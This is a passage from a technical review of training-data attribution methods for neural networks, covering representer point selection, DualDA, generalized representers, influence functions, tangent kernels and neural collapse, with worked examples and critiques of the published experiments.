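The expansion also lacks example weights in the usual sense. Sui and colleagues write each total as a weight αᵢ times the last-layer kernel, but their formula for αᵢ divides by the feature vector φ(xᵢ). In a model with one output, no single number αᵢ can make αᵢφ(xᵢ)·φ(x) equal to W*φ(x)/n for every x, unless φ(xᵢ) is parallel to W*.

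The ranking is more useful than the sum. The equal shares do not affect the order, so the ranking depends only on the specific terms, −(H⁻¹gᵢ)φ(x)/n. Each term estimates how much the output would change if example i were counted twice in training while the features stayed fixed. This is an influence function for the last layer, evaluated at W* instead of W†. Sui and colleagues note the resemblance, and their results confirm it. For each of three test photographs, they show the four training photographs with the largest positive effect and the four with the largest negative effect. Of these 24 training photographs, 22 also appear in the corresponding lists from influence functions.

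The rankings avoid the two faults of the original method. The four test photographs that had shared one list received four different lists. For one of them, Sui and colleagues varied the size of the ascent step by a factor of 20, from 0.0005 to 0.01, and the top three stayed the same. This stability is expected, since the specific terms barely change as long as W* remains close to W†.

Sui and colleagues also tested whether the method helps find wrong labels. They flipped 20 to 30 percent of the labels in three datasets, checked the training examples in order of each one's contribution to its own prediction, and retrained after every 5 percent. On photographs of horses and cars, the expansion had found about 60 more wrong labels than the original method after 40 percent of the data had been checked, an advantage of 3 percent. On the film reviews, the advantage was about 35 labels, or 1 percent.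 The third test used German credit records and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They left the original method out because they considered the penalised refit incompatible with tree ensembles, but the expansion did slightly better than influence functions. These gains are small, and the task does not check whether contributions to other predictions are right.

### A support vector machine as the last layer

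Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024), in *DualXDA*, keep the refitted copy but change the loss. Their method, DualDA, replaces the last layer with a multiclass support vector machine. For each training example, the logit of the correct class should exceed every other logit by at least 1, a gap known as the margin. If it does not, the shortfall ξᵢ is the amount still missing against the strongest rival class. The support vector machine minimises

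½‖W‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

The constant C sets the cost of shortfalls relative to the squared penalty, so a large C corresponds to a small λ.

The example weights come from the dual form of this problem, which attaches a variable βᵢc ≥ 0 to each requirement, one for every example i and class c. These dual variables multiply the amounts by which the requirements fail, and the products join the objective to form a function called the Lagrangian. Setting its derivative in ξᵢ to zero gives Σ꜀ βᵢc = C. Setting its derivative in the row of W for class c to zero gives

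w_c = Σᵢ αᵢc φ(xᵢ)

where αᵢc = C − βᵢc if c is the label of example i, and αᵢc = −βᵢc otherwise. The logit for class c is therefore again a sum of contributions αᵢc φ(xᵢ)·φ(x).

A dual variable can be positive only if its requirement holds with equality. If the correct class leads every rival by more than 1, the example's dual variables for all the rivals are zero. The dual variable for its own class must then equal C, so the example's weight is zero for every class. Only the support vectors, the examples at or inside the margin, contribute. An example inside the margin with a single strongest rival has weight C for its own class, −C for that rival and zero for the remaining classes. These weights are the same whether the example narrowly misses the margin or is badly misclassified, whereas softmax weights grow with the error.

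The value of C affects how many examples have nonzero weight. Suppose one fits a two-class support vector machine to the three-example model, requiring an output of at least 1 for label 1 and at most −1 for label −1. If C = 0.25, the solution is W = (0.5, 0). No example reaches the required output, so all three have weights of the same size (0.25, 0.25 and −0.25). If C is 3 or more, the solution is W = (2, −1), with weights 0, 2 and −3. The example at (1, 0) is then outside the margin and drops out of the sum. A user who adjusts C to get a shorter list also changes the model being explained. In this case, the score at the test point (1, 0.5) rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

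Yolcu and colleagues show that the same weights follow from the formula of Yeh and colleagues, with the shortfall as the loss. They also prove that, for examples not exactly on the margin, each contribution equals the change in the logit per unit of a tiny reduction in that example's cost. Contributions usually differ from influence functions, but they match here because the shortfalls are piecewise linear and only the penalty has curvature, which makes the matrix of second derivatives the identity. The result holds only for tiny changes with the features fixed. Removing an example entirely can change which other examples are support vectors.

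Unlike representer point selection, the support vector machine learns from the training labels and never uses the original network's outputs. The case for treating it as a copy of the network is partly theoretical. Yolcu and colleagues cite research showing that gradient descent tends towards large-margin solutions and that some networks converge to support vector machines under certain conditions. They also compared the copy with the original directly, measuring the cosine similarity of their last-layer weights and of their logits, and how often their predicted classes agreed. The similarity was high overall and about the same as for representer point selection. However, cosine similarity ignores scale, so a copy with logits half the size of the original's could still score perfectly on that measure.

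Yolcu and colleagues also argue that a short list should come from a method with naturally sparse weights. They took the copy from representer point selection, kept only as many of its largest weights as DualDA had support vectors, and set the rest to zero. Similarity to the original network fell quickly on two of three datasets. But this tests only the crudest way to shorten a list, because the remaining weights were not adjusted. Since many weightings give the same function, one can always write a class's row of W exactly with no more examples than there are features, provided the remaining weights change to compensate. The weights 0.75, 0 and −0.25 in the three-example model are an example. However, the choice of examples in such a short, exact list could be arbitrary.

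### How well DualDA performs

Yolcu and colleagues compared DualDA with eight other methods, including representer point selection and three approximations to influence functions. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST's handwritten digits, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on AwA2, a newer version of the Animals with Attributes collection. For each dataset, they explained predictions for 2,000 test images and scored the methods on seven measures. The table shows DualDA's average rank, its speed, and the accuracy of networks retrained on only the tenth of the training data ranked least important. Lower accuracy is better because it suggests that the method ranked the useful examples highly.

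| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank among nine methods | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Speed-up over the fastest influence functions, with preparation | 175 | 383 | 520 |
| The same, without preparation | 4,000 | 11,000 | 8,000 |
| Accuracy on the lowest tenth: DualDA, best C | 53.3% | 29.4% | 12.1% |
| Accuracy on the lowest tenth: representer point selection | 76.8% | 67.9% | 86.2% |
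| Accuracy on the lowest tenth: best other method | 72.7% | 44.5% | 9.2% |

Some of the other results follow almost directly from the formula. One measure checks whether the five highest-ranked training images belong to the predicted class, and DualDA scored perfectly on AwA2. Because kernel values in a ResNet are never negative, only training images of the predicted class can contribute positively. A harder version merges pairs of dissimilar classes, retrains the network, and checks whether the top examples come from the correct original class. No method scored above 0.8 on AwA2, and DualDA came second.

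DualDA also did very well at finding wrong labels on AwA2, while representer point selection did poorly. One reason may be that the two methods fit different targets. Representer point selection refits to the original network's probabilities, so if the network gave a wrong label a low probability, the refit has little error on that example. DualDA's support vector machine is fitted to the wrong label, and the example ends up inside the margin.

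The largest gap between methods appeared in a test for shortcuts. Yolcu and colleagues added a small box or a frame to some training images of one class and retrained the network, which learned to associate the mark with that class. They then added the mark to test images of other classes and checked whether each method ranked the marked training images highest when the mark caused the network to misclassify an image. On AwA2, DualDA got a perfect score of 1 and representer point selection got 0.2, while the remaining methods failed almost completely.

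This success depends heavily on C. On MNIST, DualDA failed the shortcut test with C at 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, but scored perfectly with C = 10⁻⁹. At that value, with 60,000 training images, no image could reach the margin unless kernel values were in the tens of thousands. If none does, every training image has the same weight, C, for its own class, and the ranking within the predicted class depends only on the kernel. Equal weights cannot separate marked images from unmarked ones, so the perfect score would be evidence for the kernel as a similarity measure.

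A very small C worked badly for choosing a subset of the data to train on. When Yolcu and colleagues retrained on the highest-ranked tenth of MNIST, accuracy was 40.8 percent with C = 10⁻⁹ and 98.4 percent with C = 10. With the smaller C, training on the top 70 percent of the data still gave only 89.4 percent accuracy, but training on the top 80 percent gave 98.7 percent. MNIST has ten classes of similar size, so one digit may have been almost entirely missing from the top 70 percent. Yolcu and colleagues conclude that the best C depends on both the dataset and the task. When C was chosen separately for each measure, DualDA was among the top three on most of them, but a user explaining an unfamiliar network would not have those scores to guide the choice.

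DualDA's speed is less open to question. The journal version, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu, 2025), reports that it is up to 4,100,000 times faster than the original influence functions on CIFAR-10, excluding preparation. On AwA2, the original influence functions needed 35 minutes for one test image, or almost seven weeks for all 2,000, even though Yolcu and colleagues restricted them to the last layer. DualDA took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds per image across the three datasets. It also stores features only for the support vectors. Representer point selection has most of the same speed advantage. The slow part of DualDA is training the support vector machine, because standard algorithms do not run well in parallel.

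### From training images to their pixels

A list of training images doesn't show which parts of the images matter. The second half of DualXDA, called XDA, finds them with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes an output back through the network one layer at a time and divides it among the inputs. XDA takes one training image's contribution, αᵢc φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), and passes it back twice, producing one map over the pixels of the test image and another over those of the training image. Summed over all training images, the test-image maps approximately equal the map that relevance propagation would give for the whole logit.

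In one example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a wolf, but the overall map marked the eyes and snout as evidence against "wolf". The training images that counted most against "wolf" were all foxes, and their maps highlighted the same features. Two of the wolf images that counted most in favour also showed the face clearly, and their maps marked the snout as evidence for "wolf". Yolcu and colleagues infer that foxes and other canines in the training data make the snout an unreliable sign of a wolf.

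Yolcu and colleagues checked the maps by erasing parts of a handwritten 2. The three highest-ranked training images had a similar upper arc, while the next two did not. Erasing the arc reduced the contributions of the first three by about 67 percent on average and those of the other two by 51 percent. Erasing the base reduced them by about 60 and 70 percent, respectively. Both results agree with the maps, though they concern one test image and five training images. The erasures also leave the network and its training data unchanged, so they test which pixels produce the similarity. They cannot show that training on the foxes made the network treat the snout as negative evidence.

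## Which other weights and similarities can be used?

Representer point selection and DualDA compute example weights differently, but both measure similarity with the last-layer kernel. Tsai and colleagues let the kernel vary as well. In their generalized representer, training example i contributes αᵢK(xᵢ, x) to the output at x. The weight αᵢ can be any number that doesn't depend on x, and K can be any continuous kernel. They derive this form from a set of axioms and test several combinations of weights and kernels.

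### Six axioms

Let c(i → x) be the contribution of training example i to the output at x, and c(i → j) its contribution to the output at training example j. The efficiency axiom requires the contributions at x to add up to f(x). Under the self-explanation axiom, an example that contributes nothing to its own output contributes nothing to any other. Under the symmetric zero axiom, if i and j each contribute to their own outputs and c(i → j) is zero, then c(j → i) must also be zero. Continuity means that a tiny change in the test input changes the contributions only slightly.

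The symmetric cycle axiom compares the two directions around a loop of examples. For three examples it requires

c(1 → 2) c(2 → 3) c(3 → 1) = c(1 → 3) c(3 → 2) c(2 → 1)

Suppose example 1 contributes twice as much to example 2 as example 2 does to example 1, and example 2 contributes three times as much to example 3 as example 3 does to example 2. Then example 1 must contribute six times as much to example 3 as example 3 does to example 1. Exchange rates follow the same rule when nobody can profit by exchanging money through a series of currencies and back to the first.

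The last axiom, irreducibility, requires that for any set of training examples, the matrix of their contributions to one another has a non-negative determinant.

Tsai and colleagues proved that an explanation satisfies all the axioms except efficiency if and only if c(i → x) = αᵢK(xᵢ, x) for some weights and some continuous kernel. The proof relies mainly on the symmetric cycle axiom, which makes the ratios c(i → j)/c(j → i) consistent with one another, so one can choose weights for which every ratio equals αᵢ/αⱼ. Dividing each contribution by its example's weight then gives a symmetric similarity, and the determinant condition makes it a kernel.

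The theorem is not quite right as stated. For a single example, the determinant is c(i → i), so irreducibility forbids any example from lowering its own output. Because K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is never negative, this rules out negative weights for all examples with nonzero features, although the theorem allows them. In the earlier three-example model, the example at (0, 1) has weight −0.75 and contributes −0.75 to its own output, which violates the axiom. The conflict does not appear in the proof because the proof takes the absolute value of each example's similarity to itself. It would be cleaner to apply the determinant condition to the similarities after dividing out the weights.

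### How compelling are the axioms?

Apart from efficiency, the axioms relate the contributions only to one another, not to the network. Someone could draw positive weights at random, use a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and satisfy all five axioms.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players, has axioms of a different kind. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists four for training data, stated in terms of a utility U(S), typically the performance of a model trained on the subset S. An example that never changes the utility gets zero, and two examples that always change it equally get equal scores. The scores must add up to the total utility, and the scores for a combination of two utilities must be the same combination of their separate scores. Only one set of scores satisfies all four axioms, and it depends on how the utility changes when the training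 data change. The self-explanation axiom resembles the rule about examples that never change the utility, but it applies when the explanation assigns an example no contribution to itself, not when the example had no effect on training. Generalized representers can also give two identical photographs different weights.

Tsai and colleagues defend the symmetric cycle axiom as a weaker form of symmetry and compare it to a conservation law, but they don't show that a good explanation must satisfy it. Some good explanations violate even the symmetric zero axiom. Consider a classifier that averages the labels of the two nearest training examples, with examples at positions 0, 1 and 1.5. The obvious explanation credits each of the two neighbours with half its label. The example at 1 then contributes to the prediction at 0, but the example at 0 contributes nothing to the prediction at 1, because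 the two nearest examples there are those at 1 and 1.5. No formula αᵢK(xᵢ, x) can reproduce this, even though the explanation is exact and describes how the classifier works.

The fixed weight is a restriction for networks too. If the features change during training, an example may push the output in different directions at different times, and an exact account requires a new weight and a new kernel at each step. The sum over these steps does not generally reduce to a single product of a weight and a kernel. TracIn, which adds gradient similarities from several moments of training, therefore falls outside the theorem, and Tsai and colleagues describe it as an extension of their framework to several kernels.

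The symmetry axioms also don't directly cover test inputs, because they compare what two examples contribute to each other and a test photograph contributes nothing. To cover test inputs, the theorem assumes that the axioms hold for every possible training set, including ones that contain the test photograph, with the function f unchanged. Training on a different set would usually change f.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among input features, concludes that choosing a method amounts to choosing which axioms to keep. Researchers have treated the axioms for training examples the same way. *Task-oriented Time Series Imputation Evaluation via Generalized Representers* (2024) builds on the framework but reports that its score violates some of the axioms because it estimates how label changes affect the loss. The theorem is best read as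 describing kernel machines. If a model's output is a sum over examples with a fixed kernel, its contributions have these properties.

### When an exact sum exists

With a fixed kernel, efficiency also requires the network's function to lie in the span of the n functions K(xᵢ, ·). The sum Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) can only produce weighted combinations of these functions, so the contributions cannot otherwise add up to the network's output at every input.

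With the last-layer kernel, this means that W must be a weighted sum of training feature vectors. If the only training example were at (1, 0), the second component of every such sum would be zero, so no weight could reproduce W = (0.75, −0.25). With the three examples at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), every W can be written as a weighted sum. Even W = (4/3, −2/3), which came from training without a penalty, is the exact sum with weights 10/9, 2/9 and −8/9. An exact sum can therefore exist without a penalty, but the penalty makes the loss derivatives supply the weights.

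Tsai and colleagues expect the condition to hold in typical cases. When it fails, they use the function in the span that fits the network best, and the contributions then add up to that function's output.

### Three ways to compute the weights

The surrogate derivative generalises the refit of Yeh and colleagues. One fits a function f̂ in the span to the network's outputs, with a squared penalty, and computes

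αᵢ = −(1/(λn)) ∂L(f̂(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))/∂f̂(xᵢ)

The factor 2 from the earlier formula disappears because Tsai and colleagues write the penalty with λ/2. With the last-layer kernel, the result is representer point selection.

*TICDA* (2026) applies a similar surrogate to models for tabular data. These models receive labelled rows as part of their input and predict the labels of further rows without changing their parameters. *TICDA* fits a linear regression with a squared penalty to the rows' hidden representations, using the observed labels as targets, so every labelled row contributes to the regression's parameters. The frozen-feature assumption is false here because the model computes each row's representation from all the labelled rows and, in the models studied, from their labels as well. Deleting one row would change the features of all the others.

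The target derivative avoids fitting a surrogate. It uses the network's own loss on the training labels:

αᵢ = −∂L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)/∂f(xᵢ)

For cross-entropy, this weight is again the label minus the predicted probability. Tsai and colleagues justify it as an approximation to the surrogate derivative, because the surrogate's outputs are close to the network's, which are close to the labels. But both weights are small remaining differences, and these need not be proportional. They can even have opposite signs. For a photograph's correct class, the target derivative is always positive, while the surrogate derivative can be negative, as in the refit of Yeh and colleagues.

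Tracking adds up an example's loss derivatives over the course of training. When gradient descent trains a linear model with fixed features, each step adds a multiple of φ(xᵢ) to W for every example in the current batch. The running total of these multiples is the example's weight:

αᵢ = −Σₜ (ηₜ/|Bₜ|) ∂L/∂f(xᵢ)

The sum covers the steps t whose batch Bₜ includes example i, ηₜ is the step size, and the derivative is evaluated just before the step.

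Suppose the three-example model starts at W = (0, 0), so the errors (labels minus outputs) are 1, 1 and −1, and each step adds half of each example's error to its tracked weight. After one step, the tracked weights are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and W = (1, 0). The model now fits the examples at (1, 0) and (1, 1) exactly, so their target derivatives are zero, but their tracked weights remain 0.5. After the next step, the tracked weights are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and W = (1, −0.5). After every step, the tracked sum plus the starting model's output equals the current model's output, without requiring a penalty or a stationary point.

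This method requires fixed features. As a shortcut in their experiments, Tsai and colleagues tracked the loss derivatives while training the whole network, then multiplied the totals by a kernel computed at a single point in training. Because all layers changed during training, the products need not add up to the network's output.

### The tangent kernel

The last-layer kernel ignores how the network's output depends on the parameters of the feature extractor. The tangent kernel uses the gradient of the output in all parameters θ:

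K(x, x') = ∇f(x)·∇f(x')

The tangent kernel is an inner product of gradients over all parameters, so it splits into one term per layer. For a single output f(x) = Wφ(x), the gradient with respect to W is φ(x), so the last layer's term is φ(x)·φ(x'), which is the last-layer kernel. Each earlier layer adds the inner product of the output's gradients at x and x' with respect to that layer's parameters. With several logits, the tangent kernel has an entry for every pair of classes. The last layer contributes φ(x)·φ(x') to the entries that pair a class with itself and zero to the rest.

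The tangent kernel's additional terms can reverse the sign of the similarity. Take the network f(x) = a·ReLU(b·x) with a = 1 and b = (1, 1), and the inputs (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Both inputs have the feature value 2, so the last-layer kernel is 4. The gradient with respect to b is the input itself, and the inner product of the two inputs is −6, so the tangent kernel is 4 − 6 = −2. A small training step that raises the output at one input lowers it at the other, because the change in b lowers that output more than the change in a raises it. With the tangent kernel, a training photograph in a ReLU network can therefore count against its own class even if the weights come from the labels.

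Exact sums are harder to get with this kernel, because a network is not usually linear in its gradient features. Tsai and colleagues' surrogate starts from the trained network and adds a linear correction:

f̂(x) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·(θ' − θ)

Here θ' holds the surrogate's parameters. Because the penalty applies to θ', the training examples' contributions sum to ∇f(x)·θ', and the remainder f(x) − ∇f(x)·θ is not attributed to any example. This remainder can be large. In the network f(x) = abx with a = b = x = 1, the output is 1 and ∇f(x)·θ is 2, so if the surrogate matches the network closely, the contributions add up to about 2 and the remainder is −1. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, the contributions would add up to about L times the output. They can still rank the training examples, but they no longer add up to the logit.

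The tangent kernel also changes during training, staying nearly constant only under special conditions. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) computes it at the trained parameters so that it reflects the representation the trained network uses. The method scores groups of examples by how much they reduce a surrogate's uncertainty about the output. The score has no example weights and depends on the labels only through the trained network, so relabelling a photograph without retraining would not change it.

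One can also weight the layers unequally. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) multiply each parameter group's part of the gradient by a learned number. Using 1 for the last layer and 0 elsewhere would restrict attribution to the last layer, a choice they call ad hoc. When they divided the fine-tuned parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, into 128 groups, they found large differences in how well each group's gradients predicted the effect of training on different subsets of the data. They have no true attributions to learn from, so they choose the numbers that raise the scores of the examples that already rank highest, which could reinforce mistakes in the original ranking. For methods that also involve an inverse matrix, they apply the numbers only to the test input's gradient, to save computation. The similarity is then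 generally no longer symmetric, so it isn't a kernel.

### The influence function as a weight times a kernel

Influence functions ask how the output would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Let J(θ) be the training objective and suppose that training has reached a minimum. Now add a small multiple ε of example i's loss, so that the new minimum θ(ε) satisfies

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇Lᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0

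Differentiating in ε at ε = 0 gives H dθ/dε + ∇Lᵢ = 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Hence

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇Lᵢ

The output at x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dε. By the chain rule, ∇Lᵢ is the derivative of the loss in the output, multiplied by ∇f(xᵢ). Putting these together gives

df(x)/dε = −(∂Lᵢ/∂f(xᵢ)) · ∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(xᵢ)

The first factor, with its minus sign, is the target derivative. The second is a tangent kernel with H⁻¹ in the middle, which Tsai and colleagues call the influence function kernel. It gives more weight to directions in which the objective is flat, where a small change to the objective moves the parameters a long way. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so deleting it corresponds to ε = −1/n, and the estimated effect of deletion is −1/n times this rate.

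The second factor is a kernel only if H has no negative curvature. If the objective curves downwards in some direction, an example whose gradient points that way has a negative similarity to itself. Deep networks may not meet this condition, so implementations usually apply damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H. Tsai and colleagues used a constant of 0.01.

The three-example model with penalised training (2λn = 1) shows how the quantities differ. The table divides the score of 0.625 at the test point (1, 0.5) among the examples. It also gives each example's removal effect, which is the drop in the score after deleting that example and retraining with the same penalty added to the summed loss.

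| Training example | Representer contribution | Influence estimate of the drop | Actual drop | Label times influence kernel, divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.078 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| (0, 1) | −0.375 | −0.047 | −0.075 | −0.0625 |
| Sum | 0.625 | 0.219 | 0.425 | 0.625 |

The influence estimates have the right signs and order but are too small, because deleting one of three examples is not a small change. In a linear model with squared error, dividing each estimate by 1 minus the example's leverage makes it exact. The leverage is the influence kernel between the example and itself, divided by n, and here the leverages are 0.375, 0.5 and 0.375. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives the same kind of correction in the full formula for TRAK, a 2023 method that compresses gradients by random projection and then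 applies an influence function to them. The divisor depends only on the training example, so this formula is still a weight times a kernel. In practice, TRAK leaves the divisor out. It also averages scores over several networks and shrinks small scores towards zero, which generally breaks the product form.

The last column of the table is also an exact sum. When a linear model is trained with squared error and a squared penalty, its predictions are linear in the training labels, so the labels themselves can be the weights if the influence kernel is used as the similarity. The same score divides exactly into 0.25, 0.75 and −0.375 or into 0.3125, 0.375 and −0.0625. Earlier, different weights gave the same function with one kernel, but here the kernel changes too, so the function alone doesn't determine the weights or the kernel.

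The label-weighted sum has an advantage for examples that the model fits perfectly. Weighting by the target derivative gives these examples zero influence on every prediction, because their derivative is zero. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) object to this in *Integrated Influence*. In their illustration, removing a perfectly fitted point A leaves a regression curve unchanged, so A has no influence on a nearby test point B, even though A and its neighbours jointly support the prediction at B. Zero is the correct effect of removing A, but it is a poor measure of what A contributed to the prediction.

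Yang and colleagues instead start from a baseline dataset with different labels, move the labels gradually to their true values, and add up each label's effect on the test loss along the way. For squared error, they show that the influence function is this procedure with a single step and the model's own predictions as baseline labels. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the procedure to the output of a linear model with a baseline of zero. The result depends on the baseline, which Yang and colleagues choose using a form of unlearning.

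### Which combination finds the opposing examples?

Tsai and colleagues compared weights and kernels on four two-class tasks: the handwritten digits 1 and 5 from MNIST, airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, toxic and non-toxic comments, and world and sports news from AG News. Each class had 5,000 to 6,000 training examples. The models were small three-layer convolutional networks. The image models had about 95,000 parameters, and the text models had about 1.6 million, mostly in the word embeddings.

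For each test input, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most opposed to the prediction, up to 10 percent of the data in steps of 2 percent. They retrained the network each time and recorded how much the prediction rose. They averaged the rise over 500 test cases for each image task and 2,000 for each text task, and a higher average is better.

| Weights and kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | AG News |
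|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked weights, last-layer kernel | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tracked weights, tangent kernel at initialisation | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| Tracked weights, tangent kernel halfway through training | 3.63 | 2.67 | 1.90 | 2.54 |
| Tracked weights, tangent kernel after training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Tracked weights, influence kernel | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
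| Representer point selection | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the weights of representer point selection with tracked ones raises the score from 1.65 to 2.26, and also replacing the kernel raises it to 3.26, so the kernel accounts for more of the gain. On the text tasks, the weights matter more. For AG News, tracking raises the score from 0.86 to 2.14, and the tangent kernel adds only 0.42. On MNIST, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 0.5 on either side, so the differences between kernels mean little.

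The tangent kernel is useful mainly after training. At initialisation, it scores 1.35 on CIFAR-10, well below the last-layer kernel of the trained network. For a similarity measure, reflecting the features the network has learned therefore matters more than including every layer.

Tsai and colleagues also changed only the weights, keeping the final tangent kernel fixed. The surrogate derivative scored 2.27 on CIFAR-10 and 1.88 on MNIST, the target derivative scored 2.81 and 2.41, and tracking scored 3.26 and 3.52. Tsai and colleagues suggest that loss derivatives become less informative once the network fits its data. Users who have only the finished network may therefore do at least as well with the target derivative as with a refit.

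The influence kernel did poorly on text, but Tsai and colleagues computed it from the last layer only, because H was too large for the whole network. It is therefore unclear whether the kernel or the restriction to one layer caused the low scores. TracIn scored highest on MNIST, even though it generally violates the axioms. It needs saved copies of the network from several points in training, seven in this experiment. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), which still includes representer point selection among its methods, computes TracIn from the final copy alone. For a network with one output, this version equals the target derivative times the tangent kernel, up to a factor that is the same for all training examples.

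The test's baseline is weak because it removes random examples from both classes. In a two-class task, the examples that oppose a prediction mostly come from the other class, so removing 10 percent of the data can remove a fifth of that class. This would raise the prediction even if the method had chosen the examples at random within the class. The problem might also explain part of the surrogate derivative's low scores, since its sign can disagree with the label and a list based on it may mix the classes. A fairer baseline would remove random examples from the opposing class only.

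### Penalties other than the squared norm

The formula αᵢφ(xᵢ)·φ(x) depends on the squared penalty, whose gradient is proportional to W. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (Tsai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to penalties that encourage simpler parameters. One is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

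For a linear model θ·x with the penalty λ‖θ‖₁, the condition at the minimum is

(1/n) Σᵢ L'ᵢxᵢ + λg = 0

where L'ᵢ is the derivative of example i's loss in the output. Entry j of g is the sign of θⱼ if θⱼ is nonzero, and some number between −1 and 1 otherwise. The signs alone do not reveal the size of the parameters. But multiplying entry j of the equation by |θⱼ| turns gⱼ into θⱼ, and solving for θ gives

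θ·x = Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ |θⱼ| xᵢⱼ xⱼ, where αᵢ = −L'ᵢ/(λn)

The weights have the same form as before, but the kernel is now an inner product that multiplies each feature by the size of its parameter, so features the model doesn't use contribute nothing to it.

Training the three-example model with an ℓ1 penalty and λn = 1 gives W = (0.5, 0) and example weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. At the test point (1, 0.5), the examples at (1, 0) and (1, 1) each contribute 0.25. The example at (0, 1) contributes nothing despite its weight of −1, because its only nonzero feature has a parameter of zero. With an ordinary inner product, it would contribute −0.5.

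Tsai, Zhang and colleagues tested this on logistic regressions with up to 1.36 million features by removing 1 to 5 percent of the training examples and retraining. On newsgroup posts, removing the examples that the new kernel ranked as most supportive lowered the prediction by 3.73 on average, compared with 2.47 for the same weights with an ordinary inner product and 2.58 for influence functions. The new kernel also did best on the other two datasets, handwritten digits and news articles, and when they removed opposing examples. It was about 25 to 44 times faster than influence functions. These conditions favour a representer method because the features are fixed inputs and the sum describes the original model without a refit.

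### What this gives for recommender systems

A recommender system uses a table in which most ratings are missing to predict how a user would rate an item. One common approach fits a complete table Θ, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The penalty favours tables of low rank, in which a short vector for each user and one for each item determine all the ratings.

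Let Θ = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of the nonzero singular values and U and V have orthonormal columns. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss plus λ(UVᵀ + R) is zero, for some matrix R with UᵀR = 0 and RV = 0. Multiplying from the left by UΣUᵀ turns UVᵀ + R into Θ, and so does multiplying from the right by VΣVᵀ. This gives two exact sums for the same prediction, one over other users' ratings of the same film, using the similarity between users, and one over the same user's ratings of other films, using the similarity between films.

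Either sum may be a natural explanation, depending on who asks for it. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues combine both lists in one ranking, so the contributions add up to twice the prediction. In both sums, a rating that another user gave another film contributes exactly zero, because the sums treat the learned vectors as fixed. This is the same frozen-feature assumption, although the model has no neural network. Such ratings helped to determine the vectors of all users and films, so deleting them could change the prediction.

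In a MovieLens example, a model predicted that a user with 87 past ratings would give *Star Trek VI* 3.89 out of 5. The largest contributions came from the user's ratings of *Men in Black* (a 3, contributing −4.55), *Diabolique* (a 2, −4.03), *Independence Day* (a 5, +3.52) and *Star Trek IV* (a 5, +3.12). Tsai, Zhang and colleagues consider the signs reasonable, because low ratings lowered the prediction and high ones raised it. But with squared error, a weight depends on the rating minus the model's prediction for that film, not on the rating itself. If the model had predicted the 5 for *Independence Day* exactly, that rating would have contributed nothing. The contributions also omit the scaling factor that would make them add up to the prediction, because that factor is computed from a nuclear-norm penalty, which this model did not have.

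The same applies to two-tower models, in which one neural network produces the user's vector and another the item's. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues treat both networks as fixed and assume that training has an implicit penalty, so the formula is a heuristic. It still ranked ratings well. On MovieLens, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, removing the 10 to 50 ratings it ranked as most supportive and retraining lowered the prediction by 0.227 on average. The drop was 0.096 when a fast approximation to influence functions chose the ratings, and 0.001 when they were chosen at random.

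Representer-style explanations can also help correct the training data of recommender systems that learn only from what users watched or clicked. Developers often treat everything else as disliked, although users may never have seen it. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues added up how much each supposed dislike lowered the predictions for known positive pairs involving that user or item, removed the most harmful dislikes, and retrained the model. This found slightly fewer wrongly assumed dislikes than ranking by loss did, but it improved the recommendations more.

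## What does the last layer leave out?

The last-layer kernel compares two inputs only by the features that enter the last layer. If the earlier layers have removed a difference between two photographs, that difference cannot affect the explanation. Training a classifier removes many differences, because the loss depends only on how well the network tells the classes apart. In some networks, all the training photographs of a class end up with nearly the same features.

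### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this state neural collapse. They trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and kept training after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall in this phase because the probability a network assigns to the correct class can keep rising towards 1.

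As training continued, the feature vectors of the training examples in each class c gathered around their mean, μ_c, until the variation within the class became negligible. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four. Each row of the last layer became proportional to the centred mean of its class. The network's predictions also came to agree with a simple rule that assigns an input to the class with the nearest mean, which is the classifier Hofmann and colleagues used to introduce kernels.

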